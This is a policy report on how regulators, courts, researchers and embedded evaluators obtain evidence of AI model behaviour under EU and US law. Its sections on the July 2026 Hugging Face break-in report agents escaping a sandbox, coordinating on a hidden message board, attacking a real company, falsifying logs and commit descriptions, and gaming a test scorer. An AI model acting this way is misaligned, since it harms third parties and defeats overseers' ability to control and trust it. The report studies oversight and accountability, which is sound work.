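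The Commission needs some way to check whether the answers are accurate. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, including those about evaluation results.

That would take staff, and only 40 of the 140 people at the Commission's AI Office work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A report by the Swiss think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The enforcement steps the Commission has made public so far are requests for information, which take much less work than evaluating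 a model or auditing its logs.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

Outside researchers may get more from the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms that took full effect in 2024. It places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

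Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The figure had been 120.4 million in October 2025. The legal question was whether a chatbot that writes an answer is a search engine, since the size of the service was never in doubt. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February that such a chatbot is one, because the law covers services that return results "in any format", and the Commission evidently agreed.

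OpenAI will have to assess the systemic risks of its service every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They include harm to users' physical and mental well-being, so bad medical advice could qualify. The company will also have to pay for an independent audit and give researchers access to data.

Suppose a university researcher wants to know how often ChatGPT's search answers give false reassurance about a blood clot. She would go through several steps to obtain data that are not public:

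1. She applies through an online portal to the regulator in the company's home country, or to the one in her own country, which makes an initial assessment. For OpenAI, whose European company is in Dublin, the deciding regulator would be Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
2. She shows that she belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the result and can protect the data. She discloses her funding, explains why she needs these particular data to study a systemic risk, and promises to publish her results free of charge.
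3. The Irish regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to approve her as a *vetted researcher* and send OpenAI a formal request.
4. OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, but it has to propose an alternative. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.
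5. OpenAI provides the data under the conditions in the request, which may require her to work in a secure environment and take away only her results.

The regulator decides who gets access, so OpenAI could not turn away critics on its own. The researcher could analyse the data with her own methods, whereas the outside teams that used Anthropic's Clio saw only summaries. But she could not obtain conversations that OpenAI had already deleted, since the DSA does not require companies to keep everything a researcher might later want.

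This route opened on 29 October 2025, so it has a short track record in social media research. Vermeulen and Lemoine say one early user, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, is investigating whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. That case is closer to ChatGPT than most social media research would be.

Researchers' older right to data already public on a platform has led to much conflict. In October 2025, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to obtain these data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. Verfassungsblog puts the typical length of a DSA investigation at 18 to 24 months, which is longer than many models stay in service.

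The right to public data may be less useful for studying ChatGPT than for studying a social network, because conversations with ChatGPT are private unless users share them, while posts on X are mostly public. Researchers might argue that the right lets them automatically collect ChatGPT's answers to their own questions, which would at least make black-box tests easier.

### Which ChatGPT data researchers can request

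The main uncertainty is whether the designation covers ordinary chats. ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the decision does not appear to separate the service's functions. That fits the Commission's earlier designation of Snapchat, which was based on its social network rather than its private messaging.

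OpenAI could reasonably argue that only the search function makes ChatGPT a search engine, so researchers should get data only on answers that used the web. But the DSA requires companies to assess risks from "related systems". The same model produces answers with and without web search, often within one conversation, and the user may not notice the difference. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system.

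The choice could greatly change what evidence researchers see. A question about a sore calf may well trigger a search, but months of conversation about a delusion may not, so researchers who could see only searches would miss such conversations.

Even a broad reading would leave out the hospital's assistant, which uses the API rather than ChatGPT, and Claude, which the Commission has not designated. OpenAI relied on A/B tests with live users when it launched the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. It could resist a request for the results of such tests, or for raw reasoning, by calling them trade secrets. The objection would not automatically succeed, because the Commission's rules on researcher access list A/B test results as an example of data that researchers may request.

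According to the preamble to the 2026 amendment, Commission officials may use information obtained under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. If a DSA investigation found a high rate of dangerous medical answers and the company did not agree to the figures being reused, the AI Office might have to request them again.

### What an injured person can obtain in court

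The EU's new Product Liability Directive offers another way to get evidence, through a claim for compensation. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product even if customers use it over the internet. Each EU country must implement the directive through its own laws, so details may vary.

The patient with the blood clot could sue the software firm that sold the assistant, and possibly the developer, as the maker of a defective component. Under Article 9, the patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, to the extent necessary and proportionate. The court must also protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may see a document.

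A saved copy of the conversation and the second hospital's admission record might be enough to make the claim plausible. The court could then order the company to disclose the logs, the hidden instructions and perhaps earlier complaints about missed clots. According to the directive's preamble, disclosure can include documents that a defendant must create by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. A patient could therefore ask for a count of similar failures, but the company would probably argue that searching millions of conversations was disproportionate.

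If a defendant fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut the presumption. The patient still has to prove the injury and its link to the defect, but the court presumes the link if such a defect typically causes that kind of injury. This patient would have to show that earlier treatment would have prevented some of the harm.

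A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even if the defendant has disclosed its evidence. The patient then only has to show that the defect or link is likely. This could help when the developer hands over all its evidence but nobody can explain why the model answered as it did.

The presumption against a company that fails to disclose evidence gives developers a strong incentive to hand over records, but a weaker incentive to keep them. A developer that had deleted a conversation after 30 days under its normal policy could say that it no longer had the evidence. Courts will have to decide how to treat such cases, and when a service that changes every few weeks was put on the market.

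Only people who have suffered certain kinds of harm can use the directive. These harms include death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not investment losses. An independent evaluator who has suffered no such harm cannot bring a claim to get the logs.

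## What American reporting laws and courts can bring out

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, but a few states have passed laws that require safety reports from developers. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed such a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). American courts can also order a company to hand over evidence, including conversations with its model.

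### What developers must report

SB 53 applies to developers of *frontier models*, general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions.

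All frontier developers must report a *critical safety incident* to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
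2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A missed blood clot falls far short of this definition. Even if a model falsely reassured thousands of patients and 60 of them died, the developer would probably not have to report it to California,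 because the definition does not cover bad medical advice.

A report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It need not include transcripts or exposure data. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot request them under it. The emergency office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, combined summary each year, and the first is due on 1 January 2027.

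New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports under the act will contain the same four items as California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, but developers will have only 72 hours to file them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped a requirement for outside audits. The state attorney general will enforce the act, and injured people cannot sue under it. The table compares the two laws with the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress.

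| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Department of Commerce |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Does theft of model weights count if nobody is hurt? | No | No | Yes |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required for large developers |

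Outsiders are already checking developers' conduct against the documents they publish under SB 53. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, an ability it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Anyone could read the framework and argue about its wording, but OpenAI had the fullest evidence of what the model could do.

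### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first serious test of California's definition came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to OpenAI's hacking test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible.

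Goyal and colleagues say the break-in triggered no mandatory report. A deputy director of California's emergency office agreed, telling a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the break-in with each part of the definition. The first three kinds of incident require actual harm, but the agents had injured nobody and caused limited financial damage. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that amendments to the bill had narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Without the words "death or bodily injury", the agents' escape might well have counted as a loss of control.

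The fourth kind does not require harm, but the break-in had to meet three conditions to qualify. The first is that the model used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, OpenAI's public account did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. An outside investigation later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes this condition much easier to meet.

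The second condition excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion arguably does not apply to the break-in, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that the exclusion did apply because the break-in happened during a safety test, but Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the words better.

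The remaining requirement, that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is the best reason for thinking that OpenAI did not have to report. Arguably, agents able to break into one company unaided might one day do a billion dollars' worth of damage, but most improvements in a model's abilities make that somewhat more likely, and the law does not say how large an increase is enough. The developer is also the first to judge whether the requirement is met. As Arnold and Llerena point out, the state may need details of an incident to tell whether it was reportable, and a report is supposed to provide those details.

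SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents too, but they can only report incidents they know about. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is slightly too strong for the OpenAI case, because Hugging Face had already detected and announced the attack. It fits Anthropic's case better. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic went back through its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, without anyone at Anthropic noticing at the time.

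In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Arnold and Llerena want developers to report unexpected behaviour and security failures even when nobody has been hurt. They also want regulators to be able to demand details, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape and how long the company took to notice. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) likewise say that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. New York may be able to ask for more without a new law, since its office can write rules.

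None of these proposals would help the hospital much. Governments would learn more about rare and alarming events, but the hospital needs to know how often a model makes ordinary mistakes.

### The federal review and the FRONTIER Act

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews powerful models before release. Officials finished the framework by 1 August and previewed it to selected technology companies. Semafor reported that they then told a handful of firms they would not publish it. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for a copy under the Freedom of Information Act.

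The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* suggests that publishing the framework could show adversaries what the reviewers check, a reason for secrecy that the administration has not given publicly. But the government could withhold the tests and still publish who conducts a review, how long it takes and what records a developer must supply. Without this information, an outsider cannot tell whether "reviewed by the government" means a week of hacking tests or a look at the developer's own results. The review also takes place before release, so it cannot draw on records of the new model's use.

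The FRONTIER Act would create a public system with much stronger access. Its sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire an *independent verification organisation* licensed by the Department of Commerce. The requirement would apply to developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The verifier would assess whether the company's safeguards against catastrophic risk were adequate, including when the company used its models internally. It would report at least every six months, and the department could order an extra assessment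 after an incident.

The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff, systems and any other information "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. The developer could impose security and confidentiality rules, but the verifier would have to describe in its report any important limits on its access. The public would get a redacted copy within 30 days. If federal or participating state officials thought the redactions were excessive, they could ask the department to review them.

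These powers are strong by the standards of American AI law. A verifier could plausibly demand transcripts to check whether people were getting help with biological weapons, but would find it harder to argue that transcripts about sore calves were necessary to assess a catastrophic risk. The verifier also could not give raw transcripts to an outside researcher if the developer's confidentiality rules forbade it.

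Freedman and Hadfield hope the bill will create a market for independent evaluation, with auditors and eventually insurers who have their own expertise. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill. However, developers in this market choose and pay their own verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat that verifiers could lose their licences. But it also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which removes another reason to be strict.

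Even if Congress passed the bill, the first assessments could be well over a year away. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after it licensed the first available verifier. The bill would also override state laws on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50, so it could replace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

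### Twenty million conversations

Courts can order the disclosure of evidence that none of these laws covers. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial, a process called *discovery*. If the two sides disagree, the judge decides whether a request is relevant and proportionate to the case. The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI led to what is probably the largest court-ordered handover of chatbot conversations.

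The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained models on its articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce the text. Other publishers brought similar claims in the same federal court in New York. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI objected that the order would make it break its privacy commitments to users who had nothing to do with the case.

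The order covered ordinary consumer accounts and API customers without zero data retention. If the hospital had used the standard API that summer, OpenAI would have kept the exchange about the swollen calf beyond the usual 30 days. With zero data retention, OpenAI would have had no record to preserve. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

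The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of a random sample of 20 million. The sample consisted of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI was to remove identifying details. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that might involve the publishers' work. It argued that more than 99.99 percent of the sample was irrelevant, and that a whole conversation can reveal far more about a person than a single question and answer.

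The publishers wanted the whole sample so they could see how ChatGPT used their work in practice and answer OpenAI's accusation that they had manipulated ChatGPT into copying articles. That accusation would be a weaker defence if ordinary users were getting copied text too.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations on 7 November and refused to reconsider on 2 December. She found that even conversations without copied text could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of *fair use*, the rule that allows some copying without permission. She also found that users were sufficiently protected by the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality order. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had cited a case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein noted that ChatGPT's users had given their conversations to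 the company voluntarily. He also found that Wang did not have to choose the least intrusive way of providing the evidence.

Like the publishers, an evaluator would have wanted the supposedly irrelevant conversations too, because they are needed to calculate how often copying occurs. If OpenAI's percentage was right, its search would have produced fewer than 2,000 conversations. The publishers could have counted the copied articles in those conversations, but they could not have checked what the search had missed.

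The sample is large enough to measure rare failures. A failure that occurred in 1 of every 20,000 conversations would appear about 1,000 times. Because OpenAI drew the sample at random from its own records, it avoids most of the problems with WildChat and donated chats.

But under the confidentiality order, only people working on the litigation, essentially the publishers' lawyers and experts, can see the data, and they may use it only for the litigation. An expert who noticed hundreds of dangerous answers about medication while looking for copied news articles could not publish a study of them. Some figures about copying may come out in court filings or at trial, but the conversations will probably stay confidential.

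The evidence was also old by the time the publishers won access to it. More than two years had passed since the Times sued, and the newest conversations were over a year old. They show how people used ChatGPT and how its models answered at that time. An evaluator could put the same questions to a current model, but no judge has authorised that. The sample also contains no API traffic from services like the hospital's assistant.

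### Chat logs in suits over harm

People who sue because a chatbot hurt them or a relative often begin with a transcript of their own. Matthew and Maria Raine found long conversations with ChatGPT on their 16-year-old son's phone after he died by suicide in April 2025. They sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. According to their complaint, ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, and OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, but no one stepped in.

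OpenAI denied responsibility, saying in its response that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that the family had quoted the chats selectively. It gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. Both sides may have described the chats accurately, since a model can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous answers in between. Outsiders cannot judge the balance between the two without the sealed transcripts.

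The alleged flags are especially useful evidence because they concern what OpenAI's safeguards did. A transcript alone can show that a model answered badly, but not whether the company's systems had detected the danger. If discovery confirms the Raines' account, part of the fault would lie in how OpenAI handled its warnings, which testing the model alone could not have revealed.

Some families do not have the transcript. In August 2025, a Connecticut man killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. Adams's estate sued OpenAI in December. The estate had excerpts because the son had posted videos of his chats online, but it said OpenAI had refused to provide the full history. Adams had not taken part in the chats, so her family could not export them from an account of hers.

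Settlements can keep the rest of the evidence private. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several cases brought by families of teenagers, including one over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida. The complaints remain public, but no jury will examine the companies' records in those cases.

These suits can prove that a failure happened and sometimes explain how. Like incident reports, they cannot show how common such failures are, because lawyers choose cases with severe harm and a clear connection to the chatbot. A court could order OpenAI to count harmful answers if their frequency mattered to the case.

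### What the states are trying to prove

State attorneys general are better placed to ask for such a count, since their claims concern the public rather than one family. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. They allege, for example, that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

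To show that OpenAI misled the public, the states need to compare its statements about safety with what it knew. Internal failure rates, users' complaints and A/B test results are therefore relevant, as well as individual transcripts. If OpenAI replied that bad medical answers were extremely rare, the states could ask for the logs behind that claim and have their own experts grade a sample. Those grades could be used to calculate the failure rate that the hospital's evaluator wants, at least for ChatGPT.

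After announcing an investigation, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face. He alleged that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state can now demand internal records of an incident that its own emergency office said OpenAI did not have to report. Members of Congress had already asked OpenAI for key records, with little success.

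States that sue over unfair or deceptive business practices can generally seek fines and court orders that change how a company behaves. A settlement could therefore require OpenAI to report failure rates regularly, as Cruise's agreement with NHTSA required Cruise to report its miles. A settlement could also end a case before the states' experts had graded any conversations.

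## Evaluators who work inside the developer

Lawsuits and reporting laws usually bring out evidence long after the event. A developer can also invite evaluators in and show them recent records. OpenAI and Anthropic both began doing this in 2026, and people soon argued about who controlled the evaluators' work.

### Access and independence

Access is what an evaluator can see and do, while independence is how far the evaluator, rather than the developer, decides what to examine and publish. An evaluator can have one without the other. The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model could not see inside it, but they chose their own question and used their own hospital's records. Epic's engineers could see everything but had less independence because they worked for Epic.

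Independence depends on at least five things:

1. Who chooses the questions. If a developer asks an evaluator to look only at biological weapons, the evaluator will not find out about missed blood clots.
2. Who selects the records. An evaluator can grade every transcript correctly and still get the wrong failure rate if the developer picked the transcripts.
3. Who pays, and whether the evaluator needs the developer's business or goodwill in future.
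4. Who edits the report, including who decides what counts as a trade secret.
5. Whether a second team can repeat the work and catch mistakes.

Anthropic ran questions from groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR on Claude conversations. The groups had considerable independence in choosing the questions but very little say in which records were used.

### Six days at OpenAI

The fullest public example of an inside investigation concerns the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which California's emergency office said OpenAI did not have to report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, worked on the investigation under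 contract to METR.

Evaluators working inside OpenAI found that about 1,200 agents, which the company had meant to keep isolated from one another, had been communicating on an improvised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion in its own systems but could not have seen the discussions that led to it.

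The investigators also revised the likely motive. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer for OpenAI's hacking test worked, rather than to get the test's answers, as it had first seemed. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs could not be broken into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to pass anyway. They had worked out what to submit, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company partly to get around this check, which, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up.

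Much of the evidence for this came from the agents' raw reasoning, which showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment, and joined because they thought it would help the group. An outsider who saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to tell whether they had misunderstood the limits or ignored them.

### How the investigators got the records

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit at the end of July. It supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way are useful for learning how an attack happened, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many agents took part or what the others were doing.

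The investigators asked how OpenAI had put the collection together and noted what might be missing. OpenAI invited them back twice in August. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Some were already in the first set, so the total was about 1,300. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. They say the later visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly.

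They could check whether the transcripts were complete because they had the message board too. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity, though many transcripts had gaps. An evaluator could similarly pick 100 messages at random from the hospital's own log and look for them in the conversations the developer handed over, to check whether any conversations were missing.

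The check is weaker in this case because both sets of records came from OpenAI. OpenAI also did not copy the message board until 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but cannot rule it out.

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications that investigators found were all small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. More skilful falsification would be harder to find. Evaluators usually worry that a company might delete or select its records, but in this investigation the agents under suspicion could change the records too.

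The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. OpenAI agreed to several of their requests, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They also could not run new tests on the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

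### A suspect as research assistant

Many of the transcripts were millions of *tokens* long (tokens are the words or parts of words that a model processes), so three people could not read them all in six days. The investigators gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The other 5 percent or so of the agents in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol.

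The analysis contained errors, and the investigators took a while to notice some of them. One agent doing the analysis missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. These agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent under study had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

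Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. METR had already found, in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, that such agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts, and that on hard tasks they often broke constraints and acted deceptively.

The investigators were independent of OpenAI's staff but relied heavily on the company's model. Another developer's model might have made different mistakes and so provided a useful check, but OpenAI might have been reluctant to let a competitor process its confidential transcripts. The investigators say a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible" without AI assistance.

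### What OpenAI controlled

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had published the day before as suitable for such an investigation. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It was a reasonable question, and the impossible tasks turned out to be an important part of the explanation.

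The limits on the investigation mattered more. OpenAI restricted it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents might have done worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its plans to prevent a repeat.

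OpenAI let the investigators use its models for free but did not pay them for the work. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. They could not have spent this on other things, as they could a fee, but without it they would have needed a large budget or had to run a much smaller investigation.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a description of the investigation's general scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than a hundred passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. They also stated at the front of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. This statement is useful because readers can't see what was removed and need someone who has seen it to tell them whether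 it matters.

OpenAI influenced more than the redactions. After hearing its comments, the investigators made corrections and changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone. They also disclose in a footnote that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

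Refusing payment is not enough to make an evaluator independent. METR needs good relations with developers to do its work, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR next time.

### Whether it was a real investigation

Wijk and colleagues say the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". A critic could reasonably disagree, since an airline cannot tell crash investigators which dates to examine or put its maintenance practices off limits. After the break-in, the public most needed to know whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate and whether something similar could happen again, but the terms kept the investigators from answering either question.

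*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an earlier essay by a critic worried about human extinction, makes the more general argument that outside evaluations have ended up helping AI companies. A company can gain credibility from letting evaluators in, even if their work has little effect on what it does next.

The objection is convincing if people treat the report as an assessment of OpenAI, but the report is a much better study of the agents than the critics' argument suggests. OpenAI had strong reasons to keep the 700 cooperating attackers and the falsified transcripts from the public, but the investigators published both findings. They also got better records after pointing out flaws in the first set, which a company interested only in good publicity might have refused to provide.

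A second team would find it hard to check the work. Hugging Face's records confirm when it cut off the agents' access, but not what the agents discussed beforehand. The second team would need OpenAI's permission to see the full transcripts, and might also want a different model to analyse them, given the errors the first team found.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and others, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that can describe such differences in rigour. They range from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Six days of work on an agreed set of questions seems to belong near the bottom of that range. A permanent team that could retrieve records without asking the developer to select them would be closer to the top.

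### The promises of September 2026

Two and a half weeks after the report came out, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to accepting *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. The commitment appeared in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which cites the Hugging Face incident as one reason to slow the development of AI.

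Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's own publications could not replace an embedded evaluator. He noted that the company's documents already ran to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An embedded evaluator could look for what the company left out.

Amodei compared the arrangement with banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic was offering similar access to evaluators with no public authority behind them, whereas bank supervisors work for an authority with legal powers, and the bank cannot replace them with a more lenient firm.

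OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar commitment. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum responded on 18 September with a letter setting out its conditions. The coalition includes METR and an auditing institute founded by Brundage, a former OpenAI employee. It wanted evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and premises as a company's internal assessors. It also wanted them to be able to speak to the board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation. The letter's signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

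The coalition also asked each company to admit evaluators with different specialities and points of view. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI risk. Evaluators who share the movement's concerns may look hard for signs of catastrophe and pay less attention to bad medical advice, even if no developer funds or influences them. A second team with other interests might choose different questions.

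### The dispute over publication

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In October, however, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

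The companies were worried about trade secrets, especially that an embedded evaluator might take them to a competitor. They were discussing whether their own employees should watch the evaluators work, and whether to bar people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Both measures would have drawbacks. Employees may be less willing to tell an evaluator about a problem if a colleague is listening. An evaluator who can work at only one company cannot directly compare it with others, and may become more dependent on it for work. Barring evaluators from immediately joining a competitor's technical staff might protect secrets with less damage to the evaluation.

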